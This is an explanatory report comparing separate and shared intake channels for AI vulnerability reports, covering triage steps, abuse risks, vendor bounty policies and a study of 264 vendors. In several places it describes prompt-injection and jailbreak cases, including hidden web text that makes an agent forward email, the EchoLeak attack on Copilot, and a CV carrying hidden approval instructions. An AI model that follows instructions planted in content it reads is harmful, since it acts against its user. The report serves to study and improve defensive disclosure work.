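# Separate or shared intake for AI vulnerability reports: effects on triage and prioritisation

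## Reports, triage and what a separate channel separates

Software companies learn of many of their security flaws from outsiders, including independent researchers, academics, hobbyists and occasionally ordinary users. To receive these reports, a company can publish a vulnerability disclosure programme, which explains how to report a flaw and what rules to follow but promises no payment. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, the AI company Anthropic asks reporters for a detailed summary along with any logs, code or proof of concept. A bug bounty programme is a disclosure programme that also pays for valid reports. Google calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs). It offered between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw in its open-source software until it suspended most of that programme in October 2026. Some companies have neither kind of programme, only an email address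 with a few lines of text. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) count this bare "security contact" as its own category.

Companies that sell AI products have to decide where reports of flaws in those products should go. They can take them through the general bounty programme, alongside reports of login bugs and leaking databases, or through a dedicated channel with its own entry point and rules.

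### AI reports and AI-written reports

An AI report is a report of a flaw in an AI system or AI feature, whoever or whatever wrote it. An AI-written report is a report on any product, produced largely by an AI tool. News coverage often confuses the two. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes Google's pause of its open-source programme after automated submissions about open-source code, most of them invalid, overwhelmed the company. A reader could easily take the headline to mean that the reports were about flaws in AI. Reports of flaws in open-source projects closely tied to Google's AI products already went to a different programme, the company's AI VRP.

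Anthropic's bug bounty policy, published in May 2026, has separate rules for reports written by AI and reports about a model's output. The company reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports "written by AI" as not applicable. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. A single report can fall under both rules, for example when someone uses a chatbot to write up a jailbreak.

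AI-written reports affect the handling of reports about AI vulnerabilities because both enter the same queues. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for clients including OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that AI has made reports so easy to submit that valid and worthless ones have both increased about tenfold. That is a round figure from an essay, but if valid reports have also increased, a better filter won't be enough, because someone still has to read them.

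### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The word "flaw" needs a broad meaning when applied to AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This covers data theft as well as bad advice.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid, usually in the user's own session. For example, a user might get instructions for making a poison by asking the chatbot for a scene in a novel. Anthropic singles out universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful requests.

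The other two are forms of prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems, and IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises how an earlier edition distinguished the two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that makes the model do something unintended or unauthorised. For example, a customer might tell a shop's support bot to ignore its instructions and issue a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads content containing instructions that make it act against its user. For example, white text on a white web page might tell an AI browsing agent to forward its user's email to a stranger.

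The boundary between jailbreaks and direct injection is blurry, since both consist of a user typing a crafted prompt. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish because its victim is someone other than the user typing the prompt. That makes it much more like a conventional security flaw, which is one reason "AI report" may be too coarse a category for routing. Other AI reports concern abuse risks, meaning harm from using a product feature in an unexpected way, usually at scale, without breaking any security barrier.

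### One report from submission to disclosure

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard for handling vulnerabilities into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Inside a company, the validation and prioritisation phase has several smaller steps, and most of the trouble with AI reports arises in this phase.

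Suppose a researcher finds the web page with the white text and fills in the company's form, describing the page, the agent and what happened to the email. For an ordinary bug, the company would mostly need the steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept. For an AI flaw, the developers also want to know the model, its version, how she reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another firm's product) and her location, which affects what laws apply. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box, so the report may lack facts that the next person to handle it needs.

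The next step is to acknowledge the report, which OpenAI (2025), in its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, aims to do within three business days. Anthropic makes the same commitment for its bounty. The person who answers may not work for the company. The software firm GitLab, for example, uses HackerOne, another bounty platform. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's triage team responds first and validates the report with the researcher before passing it on. GitLab's own staff usually trust that validation and do not always repeat it.

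Someone then has to check whether the report describes a real flaw that the programme covers. At GitLab the possible answers include "out of scope", "informative", "duplicate" and "feature". "Feature" means that the product works as its makers intended. With AI products, this is often the answer people dispute.

Checking validity includes trying to reproduce the flaw. Staff can usually reproduce a database error, but they may not be able to reproduce a flaw in a language model, because the same input can produce different outputs. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes how, when an attack fails to repeat, Google's staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred attempts. When OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety flaws, it required that the behaviour in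 attacks like the one on the web page be reproducible at least half the time.

Staff also compare the report with earlier ones. Anthropic pays only for the first report it received of a vulnerability, if it can fully reproduce it, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If the report passes this check, staff rate its severity. GitLab calculates a score from 0 to 10 using a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and sets the severity level from that score.

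GitLab's staff then copy the report into the company's issue tracker, add labels and a due date, notify the people concerned, and mark the report as "triaged". Triage is the whole process of deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who must act on it. For the white-text report, triage ends when the team that builds the browsing agent has been assigned a confirmed issue with a severity rating.

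That team is responsible for the fix. CERT/CC regards a software patch as the ideal remedy but allows for others, which are common for AI flaws. Examples include a filter on incoming text, a confirmation step before the agent sends mail, and further training of the model. These are better called mitigations, since they may make the attack rarer without making it impossible. The researcher can help by confirming that the fix works.

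GitLab sometimes pays part of an award at triage, before the flaw is fixed. Disclosure generally comes later. OpenAI asks reporters to keep the details private until it has a solution or a sufficient mitigation, and then agrees a timeline with them. It may also assign a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but generally only for software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. Since hosted models run on the vendor's servers, many repaired AI flaws will not appear in the catalogue, which leaves outsiders with little data on how quickly companies deal with AI reports.

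### The five parts of a channel

Separation is a matter of degree, because a company can separate or share each of five things: the entry form, the scope rules, the queue, the triage staff, and the reward table or the panel that applies it.

The entry form is the most visible part of a separate channel. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats and, below it, a link for ordinary security vulnerabilities. Separate forms let a company ask each reporter the right questions, but the reporter has to work out which form to use. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report and that this confuses even experienced AI researchers. Anthropic, for example, besides the form, gave one address for jailbreaks in its disclosure policy as of December 2025 and a different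 one in its bounty policy of May 2026.

Scope rules determine which reports count, and a company can write separate ones for AI without building anything else. Google (2023) did roughly this when it extended its programme to generative AI. It published criteria for AI flaws, ruled out harmful uses that other tools already make possible, and directed copyright complaints to an existing reporting channel.

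A separate queue changes which reports AI vulnerability reports compete with. GitLab's staff take the oldest reports first. Under such a rule, a report of a serious prompt injection that arrives behind four hundred AI-written reports on other products waits for all of them, unless someone moves it forward. A separate queue would avoid that wait, as long as it didn't fill with AI-written reports too.

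Separate intake channels can share triage staff. OpenAI's safety bounty has its own page and scope, but the company's safety and security bounty teams both triage the submissions and may move a report from one programme to the other. Conversely, a programme can use one form and have a specialist pick out the AI reports, but picking them out is already triage work.

A separate AI programme can still use one reward table for different kinds of report. Google's AI VRP has a single table for abuse and security issues, and one panel makes the decisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

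Most real arrangements lie somewhere along the following range.

| Part | Fully shared | Track in a general programme | Fully separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry form | One form for all reports | One form with an AI category | Own form or address |
| Scope rules | General rules only | General rules plus AI clauses | Own rules |
| Queue | Shared | Shared, sometimes with an AI label | Own queue |
| Triage staff | General security staff | General staff who consult AI specialists | AI safety or abuse specialists |
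| Rewards | General table and panel | General table, sometimes with AI entries | Own table and panel |

Google's 2023 extension was a track within its existing bounty program. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is closer to a separate channel. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and wait for an invitation, and the company sends anyone reporting an ordinary web flaw elsewhere. The invitation still comes through HackerOne, which also hosts Anthropic's general bounty.

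Some of the five parts are easier to study than others. Companies publish their forms, scope rules and reward tables because reporters need them. They have much less reason to publish who reads the reports and in what order. Piao and colleagues added two elements to an older scheme for coding policies, one for separate AI contact channels and one for AI-specific response times. Both cover what a vendor has announced, but a vendor with a separate address may still have the same people reading both inboxes.

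### Measuring speed and quality

Five measures help in comparing one arrangement with another, and each has a catch.

Time to first response is the time between a report's submission and the first human response. HackerOne's *Response Target Metrics* defines that response as a public comment or a change of status or severity by a team member, and excludes most automated replies. HackerOne recommends responding within one business day and sets a maximum of five.

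Time to triage decision runs from submission until staff accept or close the report. HackerOne's "time to triage" is slightly narrower because it ends when a report enters the triaged state, and staff can close a report without putting it in that state. HackerOne's recommended time to triage is two business days, and its maximum is ten.

Recorded triage times depend on which days are counted. HackerOne excludes time the company spends waiting for the reporter to supply more information. A sample policy in HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* promises a decision within three business days for critical reports and ten for medium and low ones, but starts counting only once the company has enough information to reproduce the issue. If staff need eight business days of correspondence to get that information and decide two business days later, the company can truthfully record two days even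 though the reporter waited ten. Because AI flaws are hard to reproduce, this way of counting is especially likely to understate how long reporters wait in AI channels.

Time to mitigation is the time from submission to a change in the product that stops or limits the harm. The nearest standard figure is HackerOne's time to close, for which 30 business days is recommended. It is a poor substitute because rejected reports, duplicates and spam also count as closed. If a channel receives 100 reports, rejects 80 of them after one day each and fixes the other 20 after 60 days each, its average time to close is (80 × 1 + 20 × 60) / 100, or 12.8 days, while its average time to mitigation is 60 days.

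The share of valid reports is the number that staff accept divided by the number they decide. Brown and Jaycox give a stricter measure for Google's first year of AI bounties, the share of reports that led a product team to mitigate something. It was about one in six of more than 140 reports, much the same as in Google's bounties generally. Any such share depends heavily on scope. If a company stops accepting jailbreaks and people keep sending them, its share of valid reports falls even though the reports are no worse.

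The share rerouted is the proportion of reports that staff move to another programme or team after submission. A high share suggests that reporters cannot tell which form to use, and each move is likely to delay the report. A low share is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the rules are clear or that staff close misdirected reports instead of passing them on.

A company that sells AI products therefore has to decide which of the five parts of its intake to separate, and it can decide differently for a jailbreak, for hidden text that hijacks an agent, and for a login bug on the chatbot's website.

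## How abuse risks built into product features differ from bugs

Some AI vulnerability reports describe products that work as designed but still let someone do harm. Google opened its bounty programme to reports of such abuse risks in 2018, and in 2023 it extended its rules for those reports to generative AI.

Google's *What is an abuse risk?* uses the term for any feature that can cause unforeseen harm to users or the platform if someone uses it in a way its makers did not plan for. It describes a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, but says abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Google argues that it often shouldn't switch off such a feature, because ordinary users want it, and has to make large-scale exploitation harder instead.

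### Contact lookups and fake reviews

One of Google's examples is a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which of their friends use the app. Without a quota, a spammer can submit millions of phone numbers and build a database of users to target. The harm comes from the number of lookups, because each one on its own is legitimate and looks the same as any other user's.

Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* that this was possible on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. They generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers and ran them through the service's contact lookup, using one university server and five accounts. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second. They found 3.5 billion accounts, and WhatsApp did not stop them.

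WhatsApp couldn't remove the lookup, because people need it to find each other. A crude cap on queries would also have been a problem, because it would treat repeated lookups of existing contacts like lookups of strangers. So WhatsApp built counters that estimate how many different accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of their account, and uses them to detect scrapers. A limit like this makes abuse harder but not impossible. If the cap were 10,000 different numbers per account (an invented figure), checking 63 billion numbers would take 6.3 million accounts.

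Google's other example, in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, comes from Google Maps. A technique for shifting a listing's rating with a large volume of undetected fake reviews qualifies for a reward, but a report that one business probably has fake ratings does not. The report about one business identifies a case of abuse that a moderator can deal with by deleting the reviews, while the technique reveals a gap in Google's detection that could affect every listing.

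Henson and Hupa (2020), in *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers*, make the same distinction based on the remedy. Google pays for reports that lead to changes in product code, but not for reports that lead it to remove individual pieces of content. In the reward programme's first two years, researchers helped Google identify more than 750 previously unknown abuse risks.

### Five differences from bugs

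These examples suggest five differences between an ordinary bug and an abuse risk.

| | Bug | Abuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as broken | The product does something its makers did not intend | The feature works as intended, but its safeguards are too weak |
| Who the victim is | One user may be enough | Usually many users, or the platform as a whole |
| What a fix is | A patch that removes the flaw | Limits and detection that leave the feature working |
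| When the case can be closed | When the attack no longer works | When abuse has become rare or expensive enough |
| Which team has the expertise | Security engineers and the owners of the code | Specialists in product abuse, working with the owners of the feature |

Abuse risks built into features are sometimes hard to tell apart from bugs. A missing quota looks a lot like a bug, and adding one means changing the code. But someone has to choose the limit, and any limit is a compromise between annoying heavy users and helping spammers. Fixing a page that shows one customer another customer's invoices involves no such compromise.

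This also makes it harder to say when a case is finished. Gegenhuber and colleagues helped retest WhatsApp and confirmed that the new limits were working by early October 2025. It was reasonable to close their report then, but someone has to keep monitoring for abuse because a spammer can open more accounts or query more slowly.

Google's staff first decide whether a report concerns a security flaw, an abuse risk serious enough to act on, or nothing that needs action. Specialists in product abuse, who belong to the Trust & Safety team, take the reports that involve no conventional security flaw but could still lead to harm. A security engineer can usually tell whether a request should have succeeded, but may not know how sellers of fake reviews operate.

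### Scale, privacy and slower assessment

People can misuse almost any feature once, so Google treats an abuse risk as significant only if the attack can scale up or has consequences for privacy. Bulk fake reviews qualify because of their scale, while a feature that let a stranger find out where someone lives could qualify on privacy grounds even if it exposed only a few people. The attack also needs a victim, so Google will most likely reject a report if the attack affects only the attacker's own experience of the product. The number of users at risk and the sensitivity of their data then affect the reward, through a grid of probability and impact.

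Abuse at scale is hard to demonstrate because Google's rules tell researchers to target only their own accounts and avoid disrupting other users. A researcher can't post ten thousand fake reviews to test whether anyone notices, so she has to describe the attack and argue that it would work. The most common reason Google gives for rejecting a report is that its staff don't see the critical severity of the proposed scenario, and it invites reporters to reply with more detail.

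Google warns that abuse reports "may take longer to assess" than reporters expect. It says staff have to investigate how a real attack would take place to review Google's existing defences, and study attackers' motives to judge impact and likelihood. For fake reviews, that might mean finding out how many get past the detection system and who would pay for them. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from an FAQ that gives no figures on how long abuse or bug reports take. If it is right, a separate queue would not shorten the investigation itself, although having staff who already knew the market for fake reviews might.

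The WhatsApp reports took over a year, and slow investigation doesn't seem to have been the main reason. The researchers first told Meta about the weak rate limits in September 2024. In March 2025 they sent a second report that explicitly mentioned phone numbers, and Meta marked it as a duplicate two days later. In April they wrote that large-scale enumeration had succeeded. Meta replied with a standard questionnaire about enumeration attacks, then closed the report as "not applicable". It asked for a meeting only in late August, after the researchers sent a preprint and a publication date.

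Meta evidently knew about this kind of attack, since it had a questionnaire for it. Its staff may have missed how much the scale mattered, or may have had too many reports to read. The company later told the researchers that it was improving its triage to respond faster to academic reports "involving additional complexity". It also said it had been working on some of the new defences before the study.

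### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of Google's bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to define, which is a problem for a programme that pays the first person to report something. And there may be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, so it may not be feasible to fully mitigate them.

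I would not put equal weight on all three.

 

The point about the user's own session is the strongest. It applies the victim test from Google's abuse rules to a chatbot. If someone coaxes a model into swearing at them, nobody else is affected. The test works less well when a model gives instructions for making a poison, because the potential victim is outside the conversation. Google's rules partly deal with this by excluding harmful answers that are already available online, but that exclusion covers fewer cases as models become able to give help that a search engine can't.

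Duplicate reports are a problem mainly because they make it hard to decide whom to pay. A company could read jailbreak reports and learn from them without paying for any.

Google pays for techniques that get large numbers of fake reviews past its detection, even though there is no obvious limit to the ways of posting them. An endless supply of jailbreaks is therefore not enough reason to refuse to pay for any. Google could pay only for those that work across many harmful requests, as Anthropic does with universal jailbreaks.

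Brown and Jaycox accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, and they planned research grants to find ways to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. But Google kept the exclusion when it launched its AI VRP in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes a statement in which the company said it didn't believe a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asked people to report these issues through its in-product tools, with details of the model and the context.

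### Indirect prompt injection has features of both

Indirect prompt injection passes the victim test. Tech-ish (2025), a technology news site, lists two of Google's examples of attacks that qualify for its AI bounty: a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that makes a model summarise a user's emails and send the summary to an attacker. SecurityWeek lists "prompt injections" among the programme's exclusions, but the exclusion presumably refers to prompts that users type into their own sessions. According to heise online's *Google*, the programme accepts injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account.

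The attack therefore looks like a bug in its effects, but its cause is more like that of an abuse risk. Suppose an assistant reads an email saying that a meeting has moved to three o'clock and updates the calendar, as its owner wants. An attacker who uses hidden text to make the assistant forward the inbox exploits the same ability to act on what it reads.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this ability is so hard to make safe. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats that text as an instruction.

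A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives its developer's instructions and any outside document as one run of text, and it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV containing hidden instructions to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or mark the CV as data, but both measures only make the attack less likely to work. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and argues that companies will have to manage the remaining risk.

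The recommended defences are similar to WhatsApp's limits. One is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so a stranger's email can't trigger an action the stranger couldn't take. Another is to log the model's actions and look for failed attempts, since attackers usually need several tries. Neither defence removes the model's tendency to follow the text.

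Some prompt injection reports end in an ordinary patch and others do not. Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, has had both kinds. Willison (2025) noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through the tool's browser agent as "known issues", which made them ineligible for rewards while the company worked on fixes. Google patched another injection, which relied on a file-search function that did not check its input properly. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in "Antigravity"* describes how that injection got around the tool's strictest security setting. Triage staff therefore can't tell from the label "prompt injection" whether they have a bug to fix or a risk to manage.

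Companies also classify the attack differently. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the top category in Google's AI programme is for attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". OpenAI puts hijacking a victim's agent in its safety bounty, and sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its security bounty.

### Whether only the outcome matters

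On a simpler view, which Piao and colleagues describe as outcome-oriented, most of these distinctions matter little. Whether an attack violates a security property, such as the confidentiality of data, matters much more than how the attack works. If a command leaks customer records, the company should fix the problem whether the command worked through SQL or through a prompt. AI vulnerabilities are then not a special kind, and the existing rules already cover them. Piao and colleagues think most vendors take this view, because 82% have no disclosure rules specific to AI. That is weak evidence, since many of those vendors have no disclosure policy at all.

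The outcome view works well for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because triage staff can see that the attack is serious without a theory of language models. Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's emails and files. Fortune (2025) reported that the attacker sent an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read it in the background, pulled sensitive data out of internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

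The outcome view also fits what vendors accept. The policies that Piao and colleagues studied listed data access as in scope nine times and never as out of scope. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaking in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7. These numbers are small, and the comparison is slightly biased towards the outcome view because "data access" is a harm, while "prompt injection" is a technique that may do no harm at all.

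Judging reports only by their outcomes helps less with what happens after a company accepts them. A leak through SQL and a leak through a prompt can be equally severe, but developers can remove the cause of the SQL leak and may only be able to make the prompt leak rarer. OpenAI takes this into account when deciding what to accept. Outside the categories listed for its safety bounty, it may reward a flaw that opens a direct path to user harm, provided there are also "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition it would have no reason to add if only outcomes mattered.

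People can also disagree about whether a harmful outcome is the product's fault. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a four-week search for the right channel, first at GitHub and then at its owner, Microsoft. The vendor eventually answered that the problem was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should mitigate it.

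Jailbreaks, hallucinations and biased or toxic answers are hard to place under the outcome view because they usually leave data and accounts untouched. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported incidents involving the vendors they studied, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come largely from media reports and probably overstate the share of newsworthy failures, but the gap is large. Piao and colleagues suggest that people now expect vendors to prevent more harm.

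Ordinary abuse risks also fit the outcome view poorly. WhatsApp described the researchers' data as basic information that people had made available to "everyone", and by that description no single lookup breached anyone's confidentiality. But a list of 3.5 billion active numbers is useful to spammers and could endanger users in countries that ban the app.

A defender of the view can reply by counting more outcomes as successful attacks. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that an attack on an AI system succeeds when someone can feasibly induce behaviour that defeats one of the system's operational objectives. In its example, an attacker plants text that a security team's assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert. The team misses the incident, although the attacker has stolen nothing and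 broken into nothing. Jailbreaks would count under this definition if refusing dangerous requests were one of the system's objectives. An unprovoked hallucination would not count, because the definition requires an adversary.

Longpre and colleagues go further and define flaws broadly, without requiring an attacker. Their reporting form, FLARE-AI, accepts all such flaws. Reporters still start by stating what kind of problem they found, and their answers determine which details they must provide.

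## What AI vendors' policies say about where AI reports go

In September 2025, Piao and colleagues posted the first systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI flaws, and revised it in January 2026. Of the 264 AI vendors they examined, only 16 had some kind of separate route for AI reports. Another 96 had no public route for reports of any kind.

### How the study worked

The sample comes from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, publishes for corporate buyers. Piao and colleagues chose nine AI categories, including code assistants and providers of large models, and merged each company's products into one entry. They left out companies that only put an AI chatbot on their website.

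A study of 264 AI vendors checked each vendor's security.txt file (a standard way for websites to list a security contact), bounty platforms, web search results and the company's own site. It found a policy or contact for 168 vendors. About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty programme, 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards, and 8% had only a security contact. The study found neither a policy nor a contact for the other 36%.

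Some of that 36% may be wrongly counted, because two companies' websites wouldn't load and others may have a channel that the search missed. Missed channels are a smaller problem than the choice of vendors, since a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. Gartner's lists favour established companies, and a preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested that they had not yet addressed AI flaws. Policies that cover AI are therefore probably rarer across the whole industry than in this sample.

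Piao and colleagues sorted the text of the 168 policies into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and submission guidelines. They found 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, whose policies mentioned AI flaws, using keyword searches and manual reading. They split the relevant passages into 422 units and coded each one, for example as an excluded category or an alternative submission channel.

To test the coding, two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 randomly chosen units. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if the two coders would have agreed on 20 of the 100 units by chance, a kappa of 0.816 means they agreed on about 85.

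That is a good score, but it covers the whole codebook, so it doesn't show how well the coders agreed about channels in particular. The team didn't test agreement on the two elements it had added for AI contact channels and response times. It settled those by discussion, reasoning that clear subheadings in the policies left little to interpret.

### Which AI flaws vendors accept

The study's percentage for each type of flaw is a share of the times that policies listed that type as either in or out of scope, not a share of vendors.

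| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times in or out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 7 | 14% |

In their introduction, Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucinations. They seem to have divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

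The 71% for prompt injection therefore represents ten of the 264 vendors sampled, or less than 4%. Most of the others have never said publicly whether they accept such reports, so they don't necessarily refuse them.

Among vendors that exclude a type of AI flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said they couldn't reproduce such flaws reliably. Four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch the flaw directly. Amazon, for example, said that hallucinations may have no clear security impact for it to verify.

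Security and safety teams may judge a flaw's impact differently. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a security team may see no impact because nobody has gained access to anything, but a safety team probably would see one. This is a reason to have different people read such reports, though a company could do that and still use a single reporting form.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

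Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors explain which AI flaws they accept or where to report them. The 115 silent vendors accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 7 reject AI reports and 96 have no channel for reports of any kind, so the label "restrictive" is slightly misleading.

| Profile | Group | Vendors | Where an AI report can go |
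|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Active supporters | 9 | Usually a dedicated channel or a track |
| Proactive | Integrationists | 29 | The general programme |
| Proactive | Back channel | 8 | An unpaid form, address or in-product tool |
| Silent | Own policy | 66 | The general channel, with no guidance on AI |
| Silent | Policy on a bounty platform | 49 | The platform's form, which has an AI category |
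| Restrictive | AI excluded | 7 | Nowhere, although the vendor takes other reports |
| Restrictive | No channel | 96 | Nowhere |

The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that exclude AI add up to 53, but Piao and colleagues count only 48 vendors that mention AI flaws. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall findings.

Model providers are well ahead of other vendors. Of these providers, 48% mention AI flaws or products in their policies and only 8% have no reporting channel, whereas 68% of data science platforms have none. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find those platforms harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

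Integrationists, which include Apple, Amazon, Adobe and Nvidia, add AI to their existing policies. Most do this by listing products, and some also list the types of flaw they accept. They have no separate programme, rewards or evaluation for AI, so a researcher can't tell how staff will judge an AI report or roughly what it might earn.

The 49 vendors on bounty platforms whose policies don't mention AI may still receive AI reports. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have both added AI flaws to the categories on their submission forms, using a list of ten risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. A researcher can therefore select "prompt injection" when reporting to one of these vendors. The platform added that category, so it doesn't show that the vendor wants such reports, though a researcher might reasonably assume it does, and she won't know whether the flaw is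 in scope until someone replies.

A vendor may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. The study can't show how often this happens, because it covers only published policies. Ten of the vendors also run private bounty programmes whose rules only invited researchers can see.

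### Separate channels and response times

The nine active supporters are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner. Five run a dedicated channel for AI reports, such as Google's programme for abuse risks, and three have a track for them within a general programme.

The eight back-channel vendors include OpenAI, GitHub, Dropbox, Cohere and Canva. They typically don't regard AI problems as security vulnerabilities, so they exclude them from their main programmes and take reports another way, such as through an online form, a reporting button in the product or an email address for the safety team. They pay nothing for these reports. Brave, the browser maker, excludes "AI misuse" and "issues with models" in this way.

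Eight of the 13 vendors with a separate entry point use it for reports they won't pay for. An address for AI safety reports could lead to a team of specialists, or it could keep unwanted reports out of the bounty queue. Piao and colleagues couldn't tell from the policies who reads these reports, and they recommend that future research find out. They offer a "provocative simplification" in which software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists receive the AI ones.

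Piao and colleagues report no vendor that promises a different response time for AI reports. They found that 65% of the policies that mention AI include a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that don't, but these timelines cover reports in general. Companies with more developed programmes are more likely both to mention AI and to commit to a timeline, so the gap is not evidence that AI reports get faster answers.

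Piao and colleagues write that a dedicated channel or separate track "enables more streamlined triage and prioritization" of AI reports. This is plausible, but they didn't measure handling times. They support the claim with two quotations from policies, one about Google's channel for abuse risks and one about a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Both quotations only describe what the programmes are for.

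Of 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than its top bounty for an ordinary one.

Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors with no channel publish at least an email address, and that those with unpaid programmes consider paying. They don't recommend that every vendor set up a separate channel. They are unsure whether vendors that are silent on AI should state their position, and say the question needs research with those vendors.

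They do recommend dedicated mechanisms for reporting discrimination, toxicity and misinformation, so that vendors can track how common these problems are. They leave open whether bounty programmes should cover such problems. A mechanism for tracking trends could be much simpler than one for fixing individual flaws, since staff could count similar reports together without reproducing each one.

Piao and colleagues also recommend that companies whose products run on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the developer and direct researchers to its policy. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a flaw in a travel company's assistant, for example, may not know whether to tell the travel company or the developer of the underlying language model.

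### Policies compared with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 papers from four security conferences and with 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from a public database of AI failures. The policies resemble the research more than the incidents. Vendors and academics both concentrate on technical attacks, but attacks and robustness failures account for only 29% of the incidents.

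Vendors were also slower than researchers to address some attacks. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The two companies may have accepted them earlier under general rules on confidentiality.

Some dates in the study's policy history look doubtful. It dates the acceptance of prompt injection reports by Asana, a project management software company, to both March and June 2020. Both dates seem too early, because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022. The overall trend is clearer, with seven companies changing their policies on AI in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024.

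### Changes at Microsoft and Anthropic

The study's policy data end in August 2025, and several large vendors have since changed how they handle AI reports. OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety problems that it used to send to a separate channel, Google has launched an AI-specific reward programme, and Anthropic has added more ways to report jailbreaks. Microsoft has kept a single entry point.

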